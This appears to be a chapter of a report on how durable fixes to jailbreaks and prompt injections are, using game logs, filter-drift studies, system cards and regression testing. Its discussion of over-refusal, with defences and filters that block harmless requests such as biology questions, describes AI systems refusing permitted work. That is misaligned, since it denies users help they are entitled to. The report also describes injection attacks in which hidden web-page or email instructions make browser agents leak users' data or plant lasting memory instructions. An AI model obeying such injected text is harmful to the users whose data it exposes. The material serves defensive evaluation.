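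## How fixes hold up over months of use

Fixing an attack quickly limits how often attackers can use it, but only if the fix lasts. In most tests so far, researchers chose the attacks and stopped testing soon after the fix. Records of real attackers can show whether they tried the same attack again, changed it, or used it against someone else. Privacy rules prevent researchers from seeing most companies' traffic, so the most detailed evidence comes from an online game and from jailbreaks shared on public websites in 2023.

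### A game that logged every attack

In Tensor Trust, each player guards a virtual bank account with a secret access code and written instructions to a language model. Other players send the model text and try to make it reply "access granted". If they succeed, they take 5% or 10% of the balance. The instructions are in effect a system prompt, which the owner can rewrite at any time. The owner can also read every attack on the account and the model's reply.

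Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. About 416,000 were attacks on other players, and the rest were tests. Of the attacks on other players, 7.9% succeeded. The researchers grouped similar texts into families and counted a breach the first time a family broke a given account. They followed 12,531 breaches for a week each. The owner returned within the week in 27% of cases and changed the defence in 78% of those. In nine in ten changes, the owner rewrote the instructions. In most of the others, the owner switched to a different model.

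The table shows how often later attacks succeeded before and after the owner's change.

| Attacks | ASR before the change | ASR after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The exact text that broke the defence, against that defender | 86% | 36% |
| The whole family, against that defender | 52% | 22% |
| The same families, against other defenders | 25% | 26% |

The 86% comes from attacks made after the breach, so it works like a rerun of the unfixed system, and a lucky first success should not exaggerate the fall. The changes clearly helped, but more than a third of attempts still succeeded with the same text that had broken the old defence. One reason may be that many owners never checked. Owners who returned after a breach tested the attack family on their own defence within the week in only 42% of cases.

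After the change, the attack families worked about as well against the repaired accounts as against other accounts. The typical fix therefore brought an unusually weak defence up to average.

### The comparison with other defenders

A fall from 52% to 22% could have a cause other than the fix. If OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind most of the accounts, an attack might have stopped working on everybody. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each repaired account with accounts that the same family attacked over the same period:

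1. They measured the family's success rate against the breached account from the breach until the owner changed the defence.
2. They measured it again from the change until seven days after the breach.
3. They measured the family's success rate against all other defenders in the same two intervals.
4. They subtracted the change for the other defenders from the change for the breached account.

In symbols, with $T$ for the breached account and $O$ for the others, the effect is

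$$(T_{\text{after}}-T_{\text{before}})-(O_{\text{after}}-O_{\text{before}})$$

In 218 breaches, the attack family targeted the account both before and after the change. Its success rate fell 30 points against those accounts, from 54% to 24%, and 2 points against other defenders, from 30% to 28%. A general decline of the attacks therefore can't explain 28 points of the drop against the repaired accounts.

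The researchers' main estimate is slightly lower, at 24.5 points. It uses only the 203 breaches that have all four rates, and gives more weight to those with more precise rates. The 95% interval runs from 13.3 to 36.2 points, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain. Five attack families carry 45% of the weight, but the estimate stays between 22.1 and 29.5 points if any one of them is left out.

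The comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the fixes, because owners chose whether and when to change their defences, and attackers chose whether to come back. If the more skilled attackers left a repaired account for easier ones, the success rate would fall further than it would from the fix alone.

### Who is left out

The 203 breaches are 1.6% of all those in the study, and about 8% of the 2,688 that an owner followed with a change within a week. An account was included only if it was attacked again by the same family of attacks before its owner changed anything, and once more afterwards, which excluded most owners who reacted quickly. The typical change came 16.8 hours after the breach in the 203 cases, compared with 2.9 hours among all breaches that led to a change.

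The estimate also leaves out most rare attacks. The typical family in it accounted for 331 attacks during the week, compared with 37 for the typical family across all breaches that led to a change. Owners may find it easier to defend against a popular attack because they have seen it several times, so the estimate may be too optimistic for rare ones. Accounts that nobody attacked again, or whose owners never returned, provide no evidence of how well fixes work.

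The study also does not show that a fix lasts for months. Its records cover eight months, but the researchers followed each breach for only seven days.

### Similar letters and similar meanings

To decide whether two attacks belonged to the same family, Chen and colleagues compared the sets of five-character sequences in them. If the sets are $A$ and $B$, their similarity is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

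the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. A text joined a family if its estimated similarity to the family's earliest member was at least 0.6.

For example, "please tell me the balance of my account" and "please tell me the balance of the account" share 30 of 42 sequences, or 0.71, so they would be in one family. "How much money do I have" asks for the same thing but shares no sequence with either of them. If an attacker kept the idea of a blocked attack but rewrote every sentence, the new version would therefore be recorded as a new family, and if it worked, its success would not count against the fix.

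The method reliably finds close copies. A research assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study judged that 98% of the sampled pairs within families used the same technique. But of 30 pairs that fell just short of the threshold, 73% also used the same technique, so families leave out many close variants as well as complete rewordings.

The estimated effect of a fix shrinks as the families of similar attacks get wider. It is 47.4 percentage points for the identical text, 37.8 for families with a similarity of at least 0.8, 24.5 at 0.6 and 16.5 at 0.5. We would expect this if owners mostly blocked particular wordings, but wider families also start from a lower success rate, which leaves less room to fall. In the pooled figures, the success rate fell by about 58% for both the exact text and the family. We therefore can't tell from these records how much worse the fixes did against close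 variants, and we can't measure how they did against attacks that keep the meaning but change the wording.

### Attacks that change hands

Many attackers in the records adapted. In 9,621 cases, the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued past those words, which counted as a failure in the game. In 5,573 of these cases, the same attacker broke into the account within the next hour, using a different text in all but 22.

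Attacks also spread when players reused the ones that had beaten them. When an attack broke a player's defence, the player used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time. For comparable attacks that were circulating at the time but the player hadn't received, the rate was only 0.03%. Of the successful attacks that Chen and colleagues could trace this way, 23.2% used a text that the attacker had received before first using it. The attackers may have learned some of these texts elsewhere, but many probably copied what had worked on them.

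A fix in Tensor Trust protects only one account, and players can still use the attack on others. A company that runs a single chatbot can protect all its users with one fix. But if our bank rewrites its assistant's system prompt, other banks that use the same model remain exposed. Chen and colleagues suggest that attack reports could describe the technique without the full text, or release the text only after the repair. Nobody has yet tested whether either approach would reduce copying without slowing repairs.

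All of this evidence comes from a game played with virtual money on models from 2023. The fixes were mostly short instructions written by amateurs. A filter that a company trains on thousands of examples may hold up much better.

### A filter that nobody updates

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested how well a trained filter works over time. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. They trained a small language model on the first month's data to tell the two apart, then ran it unchanged on the other nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

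The old filter still caught more than nine in ten jailbreaks at the end. But a company that relied on the first month's test would have expected it to miss 2 in every 1,000 jailbreaks, and it missed 55.

People could label new prompts every week and retrain the filter on them, but this takes a lot of work. Piet and colleagues tried self-training instead, in which the filter supplies the labels:

1. The current filter labels each of the week's prompts as a jailbreak or harmless.
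2. The researchers add the prompts and these labels to the existing training data, without correcting them.
3. They train a new filter on everything collected so far and use it the following week.

The unchanged filter missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, at a threshold where it wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 1,000. Weekly self-training cut this to 0.3% at the same false positive rate. Weekly retraining on correct labels did no better.

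### Why self-training needs gradual change

Suppose the early jailbreaks all use the same role-play. Over a few months, attackers add a fake system message to it and eventually drop the role-play. While prompts contain both, the filter detects the role-play and labels them correctly. The next filter, trained on those labels, learns that the fake message is also a sign of a jailbreak, so it still catches these attacks after the role-play disappears.

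If attackers switched overnight to jailbreaks that use a fake system message, the filter would label them harmless. The next filter, trained on those labels, would then learn from hundreds of examples that such prompts are safe.

Self-training also needs a first filter whose labels are mostly correct. It helped much less when Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed when the filter wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts.

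| Retraining | Filter's own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Every week | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Every month | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |

With two months between updates, self-training was no better than leaving the filter unchanged. At a looser threshold, which wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the self-trained filter missed 3.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 2.0% for the unchanged one. Retraining on correct labels worked well at all of these intervals, so the filter's own mistakes caused more of the damage than the delay did.

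The way Piet and colleagues built the collection probably made self-training look easier than it would be in practice. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers drew ten a day, favouring templates that were popular or quickly gaining votes, and attached a different harmful request to each. Each template appeared about 40 times on average, so one that the filter had already labelled correctly would often appear again in later weeks. The growth in misses also depends on the researchers' model of how jailbreaks spread, although the other 900 jailbreaks came from dated forum posts and similar sources.

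The study also covered only jailbreaks written by people that fit in a single message and work for many different requests. Multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks made for one particular request may change faster. The study also assumed that no attacker knew about the filter or tried to get round it. An attacker who knew about it could find a jailbreak that the filter labels harmless and send it repeatedly, so that each update reinforced the mistake. Sangfor's rule that a person must confirm each new threat offers some protection, but it takes staff time.

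### Finding jailbreaks by their effects

For sudden changes, Piet and colleagues built a second system, which they call active monitoring. It doesn't look for familiar wording. Instead, it tests whether a suspicious prompt can get harmful answers to other requests:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's answer, and the system continues only if the answer looks harmful.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
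3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into that text, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small model.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

Counting kinds of harm matters because some prompts draw the same harmful answer whatever request the system inserts. A long violent story, for example, might draw a violent answer ten times, but that would count as only one kind of harm, so the system would not wrongly classify the story as a reusable jailbreak.

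On the main collection, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. The self-trained filter did better. But monitoring did better on attacks from GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that generate jailbreaks and whose output was absent from the collection. Among attacks that drew harmful answers, monitoring caught 79% of those from GCG and 51% of those from AutoDAN, while the filter caught 14% and 10%. This is a fair test of held-out attack classes, and it shows that the filter's excellent record on familiar jailbreaks was a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar ones.

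Monitoring often failed on the new attacks because the language model couldn't separate the request from meaningless text. It also acts only after the model has answered, so it can't protect against the first use of a jailbreak. It is mainly useful for finding examples for the next fix. Monitoring caught 75% of the jailbreaks that the filter missed and that drew harmful answers.

### How developers keep fixing

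Companies now run similar cycles on live products. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. According to Fortune (2025), users were already sharing prompt injections that had worked. The December update to the Atlas agent followed two months later. Besides using its automated attacker, OpenAI copies outside attackers' tactics and runs them through the same cycle. It thinks prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be completely solved.

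Fixes also have to carry over to new models, since a developer must train each model to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company tested the model on jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. OpenAI has also retired two older sets of prompt injections because recent models resist nearly all of them. Progress against known attacks can evidently last through several models, but a test that every model passes can't reveal new weaknesses.

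OpenAI therefore needed other attacks to test whether the protection generalised. Half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data. It also used adaptive multi-turn attackers that were quite different from those in training. Astra did better than its predecessors against the adaptive attackers, which is good evidence of some generalisation. The fixed tests are less informative about the size of the improvement, because the attacking models wrote those prompts to beat earlier models. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those prompts were also written to beat earlier models, part of the gap reflects how OpenAI chose them.

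The improvement against prompt injection looks much smaller in an outside test than in OpenAI's own. In the internal test, the share of injections that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21% per query, about 18-fold. The security company Gray Swan ran the outside test, using 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate per attempt fell about 3.5-fold. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in many ways, but some of the difference is probably because OpenAI trains its models against the same kind of automated attacker that it uses in the internal test.

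Outside testers can also look for weaknesses before release. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse and switched off some protections so that testers could examine others separately. Results vary greatly by type of misuse. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. He attributes improvements in robustness to developers' effort, not to more capable models. A developer's record of fixing one kind of misuse is therefore weak evidence about the others.

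### A fix that kept failing

Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can read web pages and act for the user. Before launch, Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to attack it. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes four prompt injection techniques that extracted private information from a user's Gmail account, so Perplexity knew about this class of attack early on.

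On July 25, 2025, researchers at Brave, a rival browser maker, reported that instructions hidden in a web page could take over the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser when a user asked for a summary. According to Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*, Perplexity introduced a fix on July 27, and Brave found it incomplete the next day. When Brave tested again on August 13, the weakness appeared to be gone. After publishing its findings on August 20, Brave ran further tests and found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser* also reported Brave's view that the updates had not resolved the problem.

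Brave had a commercial interest in the story, and its account doesn't include success rates. But the sequence closely matches the experiments. The August 13 test showed only that the attacks Brave tried that day had failed. On October 1, according to PPC Land, Brave reported a related weakness in which hostile instructions reached the assistant through screenshots. A fix that checked only the text of web pages would not have stopped them.

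OpenAI has repeatedly received similar reports. The security company Radware found that a single email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak data from a user's inbox (Infosecurity Magazine, *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*). Radware later bypassed ChatGPT's protections to extract user data and planted lasting instructions in the agent's memory, according to SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*.

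### Blocking the effect instead of the wording

Some fixes don't need to recognise the attack. An attacker can steal data by making an agent open a web address that contains the data, which the site's owner can then read in the site's logs. A developer could allow the agent to open only a list of trusted sites, instead of trying to detect every injection that asks for this. But many trusted sites automatically forward visitors elsewhere, so an attacker can sometimes use one to send the data to their own site.

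OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a more general rule that lets the agent open an address automatically only if a separate program, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Such an address is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. For any other address, the agent has to look for another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI applies the same protection to Atlas and Deep Research.

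This fix checks whether an address was already public. Rewording an injection doesn't change that, so the fix should hold up against new phrasings much better than a filter trained on old ones. But it covers only one attack route. A page that passes the check can still mislead the agent or contain hostile instructions, and OpenAI continues to watch for ways around the rule.

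## What a fix can break elsewhere

Suppose the bank fixes its filter after a new style of phishing request gets through. The next day, the assistant refuses to help a customer report a phishing email, a role-play jailbreak that the bank blocked months ago works again, and the assistant makes more mistakes in loan calculations. Rerunning the attack that led to the fix would reveal none of these regressions.

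### Harmless requests that a fix blocks

The simplest cause of over-refusal is a lower blocking threshold. If the filter blocks anything that scores 0.70 or more and the new phishing requests score about 0.65, lowering the threshold to 0.60 will stop them. But suppose that of 10,000 harmless questions a day, 20 score at least 0.70 and another 80 score between 0.60 and 0.70. The filter will now block 100 harmless questions a day instead of 20.

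Anthropic accepted more false positives when it gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier model. The company sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. The margin overlaps most with "low-risk dual use", which includes finding software flaws that other tools can already find. The filters block a large fraction of these requests, although Anthropic doesn't consider the requests very concerning. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refines its filters against new threats.

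Training can have the same effect without any change of threshold, as when fine-tuning on past-tense attacks made models refuse many more harmless requests.

General tests can miss an increase in refusals of harmless requests. *XSTest* consists of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) used it to test several defences, including Self-Reminder and RPO, which both add instructions to the prompt. With either defence, the model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and programming questions. On XSTest, however, the refusal rate rose from 12.2% with no defence to about 20.6% with Self-Reminder and 28.3% with RPO. Despite the extra refusals, RPO was one of the defences that adaptive attackers almost always beat.

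Stronger protection sometimes increases over-refusal, but not always. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Opus 5, however, consistently gave safe answers to harmful single-turn requests and had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects.

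Developers can also repair over-refusal later. To improve Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic consulted experts, described the permitted uses in more detail, and retrained the filter on new examples. The new version blocks far fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic checked that it still generally blocks harmful ones. Raising the filter's threshold for blocking would have let through more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones.

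### Earlier fixes that training undoes

Fine-tuning a model against a new attack can weaken its resistance to an old one, because both depend on the same parameters. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradients of the loss on the new and old attacks, meaning the directions in which changing the parameters would increase each loss fastest. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the new attack changes the loss on the old one by about

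$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

If the gradients for the old and new attacks point in similar directions, training on the new attack also strengthens the old fix. If they point in opposite directions, the old fix gets weaker, and training won't correct this unless the data still includes the old attacks. Researchers call this weakening catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is replay, which mixes some old examples into the new training data.

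Refusal training may be especially easy to undo. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier research that traced this to the first few words of an answer, which later training can easily change. It also cites a finding that models lose more safety when they are trained for another task after safety training rather than before it. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that existing methods for keeping models from forgetting earlier training can reduce such losses.

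That research is about how training for other purposes damages safety. There is much less evidence on whether one safety fix undoes another. Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, measured this by training Llama 3.1 8B against nine variants of prompt injection, one after another. They calculated the backward transfer:

$$\mathrm{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(m_{T,j}-m_{j,j}\right)$$

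Here $T$ is the number of variants, $m_{j,j}$ is the share of variant $j$'s attacks that fail just after the model has trained on that variant, and $m_{T,j}$ is the share that fail at the end of training. If the model blocks 90% of a variant's attacks just after training on it and 70% at the end, that variant contributes −0.20 to the average.

The researchers tested three existing defences on the same sequence, and all three lost some earlier protection. The strongest lost about 9 percentage points on average. COPA, the researchers' own method, gained 2.8 points. It uses reinforcement learning and most often replays the old attacks that the model currently handles worst. When the researchers replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO, a method that trains on fixed pairs of good and bad answers, the model lost 23.1 points even though it still replayed old attacks.

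An average close to zero can hide a 20-point loss on one fix if another gained 20. It can also mean that the model never learned to block the attacks well enough to have much to lose. When Sood and colleagues replayed old attacks at random, the backward transfer was +0.003, but the attack success rate was 16.3%, compared with 3.5% for the full method. COPA also lost up to about 5 points on the other models they tested. All the models were small, so the results don't show how often large developers lose earlier fixes.

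*AdaptiveGuard* reports very little forgetting, but its main test can't establish this. The filter learned to block ten jailbreak techniques one at a time. After each update, it was tested only on the technique it had just learned, and it caught every attack, or 98% on average when training stopped early. The study didn't report whether the final filter still blocked the first nine techniques.

A separate test used ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. After an update to a small set of added parameters, the filter's F1 score was about 85, and after an update to all its parameters it was 80. The second score is worse than it looks. The test had 640 harmful prompts and 314 harmless ones, so a filter that blocked everything would score

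$$100\times\frac{2\times640}{2\times640+314}\approx80.3$$

The updates used only jailbreaks, so the fully retrained filter may have learned to block almost everything. That would also explain why it caught all the attacks.

There is limited evidence on how much new fixes undo earlier ones. Researchers often test a new fix without retesting all the previous ones, and the studies that do retest them use small models. Retraining on all the retained data, as Sangfor does, should reduce this problem.

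### Layers that interfere with each other

A fix may also work well alone but badly when combined with another guardrail. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested two kinds of defence prompt, called RoP and ToP, with and without a few sample exchanges. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on HarmBench for three of the models.

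| Model | No defence | RoP | RoP with examples | ToP | ToP with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 89.7 | 95.8 | 95.9 | 91.7 | 85.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 76.8 | 93.4 | 94.3 | 94.9 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.3 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 84.8 | 93.2 |

On Llama 2, ToP helped slightly, but ToP with examples did worse than no defence at all. The study describes this decline as consistent, yet the same examples made Qwen3 safer. A developer therefore has to test the exact combination of model and guardrails that it plans to release. (SmoothLLM also appeared to raise the attack success rate on Phi-4, though that may have been chance.)

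A fix in one layer can also hide a regression in another. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. Companies that build their own products on these models write their own system prompts, so they may not benefit from the change.

Filters can make a system less capable without changing the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 sent about 8% of the test tasks, mostly science questions, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, so for a biologist it is about as unhelpful as a model that knows no biology.

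*You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025) found that jailbreak defences often make models significantly less useful. In Sood and colleagues' tests, one defence cut accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 30.0% to 13.6%. Guessing would score about 25%, because each question has four possible answers, so the defence probably blocked questions or disrupted the format of the answers rather than simply making the model forget science. A developer needs to know which happened, because a blocked question may need only a better filter, while lost knowledge requires more training.

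### Changes between model versions

A new model version can lose protection even if nobody changes a particular fix. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four versions on difficult conversations drawn from real use. The scores below are the percentages of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules.

| Category | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
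| Harassment | 70.6 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 82.2 |
| Extremism | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.5 |
| Hate | 80.8 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 86.8 |
| Self-harm | 92.6 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 95.9 |
| Violence | 80.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 84.6 |

OpenAI investigated the drop in the hate score and traced it to a problem with the test, which counted requests to translate hateful text even though OpenAI's rules allow them. OpenAI says most of the regressions are not statistically significant but doesn't identify the exceptions. The drop in the extremism score could easily be chance if it came from 3 failures in 40 conversations, but not if it came from 30 in 400. In an earlier system card, OpenAI reported "light regressions" from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 Thinking on harassment, hateful language and forbidden sexual content.

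Outside researchers have found similar reversals. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) ran a new search for attacks on each generation of Google's Gemma models. The attack success rate was 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Gemma 3 had the highest rate in all three runs, though three runs are too few for a firm conclusion. *PandaGuard* (2025) also found that Qwen3 models can be less safe than Qwen2.5.

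Models may still be getting safer overall. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that newer models were usually harder to jailbreak, especially within the same family. None of these comparisons can show that a particular fix was lost, because the model versions differ in too many other ways.

### Running a regression suite

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that a developer runs on every release to check that what used to work still does. For a guardrail, it should contain past attacks, harmless requests matched to them, and tests of ordinary ability.

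The attacks include every one that the developer has fixed, each recorded with its class and the version it worked against. The harmless requests could follow *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which keeps the task roughly the same and changes the user's intent from benign to ambiguous to malicious. The bank could ask for a genuine security notice, a sample phishing email for staff training, and a phishing email to send to customers. A filter that blocks all three is responding to the topic rather than the intent. The ability tests should run with every guardrail switched on, since customers use the system that way.

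The developer should compare each release with the best earlier version as well as the one just before it. If the only rule is that a release can't score more than 5 points below the previous one, the score could fall 20 points over four releases without breaking the rule.

Suppose the bank runs 500 attacks once each on the old and new versions of its system:

| | Blocked by the new version | Succeeded on the new version |
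|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on the old version | 60 | 90 |
| Blocked by the old version | 335 | 15 |

The attack success rate falls from 30% (150 of 500) to 21% (105 of 500). The fix newly blocks 60 attacks but lets in 15 that the old version blocked. Reporting only the 9-point improvement would hide those 15.

McNemar's test shows whether the improvement could be due to chance. It uses only the 75 attacks whose results changed. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, each of these attacks would be as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other. With $b$ newly blocked attacks and $c$ newly admitted ones, the difference $b-c$ would then have a mean of zero and a variance of about $b+c$. The test statistic is

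$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(60-15)^2}{60+15}=27$$

Chance alone would give a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, and a value of 27 or more about twice in ten million. If the results are independent, the new version is almost certainly better against this set of attacks. The evidence would be much weaker if the 60 newly blocked attacks were all variants of one template.

The bank still has to inspect the 15 newly admitted attacks, because the test only compares the number of gains with the number of losses, and an attacker can use whichever of the 15 works best. If the fix had newly blocked 30 attacks and newly admitted 30, the statistic would be zero, even though 30 old fixes might have been lost. The test also ignores how much harm each attack could do. The 60 newly blocked attacks might produce clumsy phishing emails, while one of the 15 reveals customers' account details.

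Some of the 15 may be false alarms. If 60 of the attacks each succeed half the time, the second of two runs on the same system will by chance admit about 15 attacks that the first blocked. The bank should rerun each of the 15 several times on both versions, and have someone read the answers in case the judge was wrong, as in OpenAI's hate test. It can then group the real regressions by attack class. If most are role-play attacks, for example, the new training data may have contained too few of them.

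### Judging the answer instead of the request

Over-refusal is hard to avoid when a model must either answer a request fully or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused a request for the same information that was worded slightly more suspiciously.

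OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, judges whether the answer is safe, not whether the request is acceptable. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a partial answer with only general guidance, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer according to

$$r=h\cdot s$$

where $h$ is how helpful the answer is and $s$ is how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes useful warnings and safer suggestions.

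Suppose someone asks the bank's assistant for a phishing email to use in staff training. With invented scores, a convincing email might get 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of $0.9\times0=0$. A bare refusal might get $0.1\times1=0.1$, and a list of warning signs to teach staff might get $0.6\times1=0.6$, so the model learns to give the list. This approach could also suit some of the ambiguous requests that remained after the ARES repair, which its developers advised against trying to eliminate.

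Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini. The versions had the same design, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same training data. On about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users, an automated judge found the safe-completion version safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. People then compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

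| Human ratings | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which this version was more helpful | 30% | 53% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The share of answers that people rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. On a separate set of 620 biology prompts, the two versions were equally safe, but the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale.

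Safe-completion training raised the automated helpfulness score on malicious requests by more than a point, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest possible score, so any safe answer with some useful advice counts as an improvement. The automated safety score fell slightly on malicious requests for illicit help, a decline that Yuan and colleagues think consists mostly of less serious failures. The comparison is good evidence that safe-completion training reduces the conflict between safety and usefulness on real requests, but it did not include an adaptive attacker, so it is not good evidence that the training generalises better to new jailbreaks.

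### Why passing a regression suite doesn't show generalisation

A developer who keeps changing a model until it passes the regression suite has in effect used the suite for tuning, so a pass is weak evidence about attacks outside it. This is true even if the suite's exact texts never enter the training data, though texts from public test sets may. HarmBench has been public since early 2024, and Wang and colleagues ran two extra experiments to check whether newer models did well on it because they had seen it in training.

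The Gemma results show that testing with old attacks can make a new model look much safer than it is. Harmful attacks found on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A suite made from the attacks that beat Gemma 2 would therefore have succeeded against Gemma 3 at most 7.9% of the time, while a new search reached a success rate of 33.7%.

Developers eventually replace tests that have become too easy. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said its standard test of forbidden content was no longer useful for measuring small improvements, because recent models passed almost all of it. Before GPT-5.4, it replaced a jailbreak test based on StrongReject with a harder one that uses multi-turn attackers.

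An easy test can still be very good at detecting lost fixes. If the last five versions blocked all 500 attacks and the next lets three through, something has probably gone wrong. Old jailbreaks also need to stay blocked because they remain online, where people with no special skill can copy them. A developer can also run the test after every change to a filter, system prompt or model, and find which change caused a problem before customers notice it.
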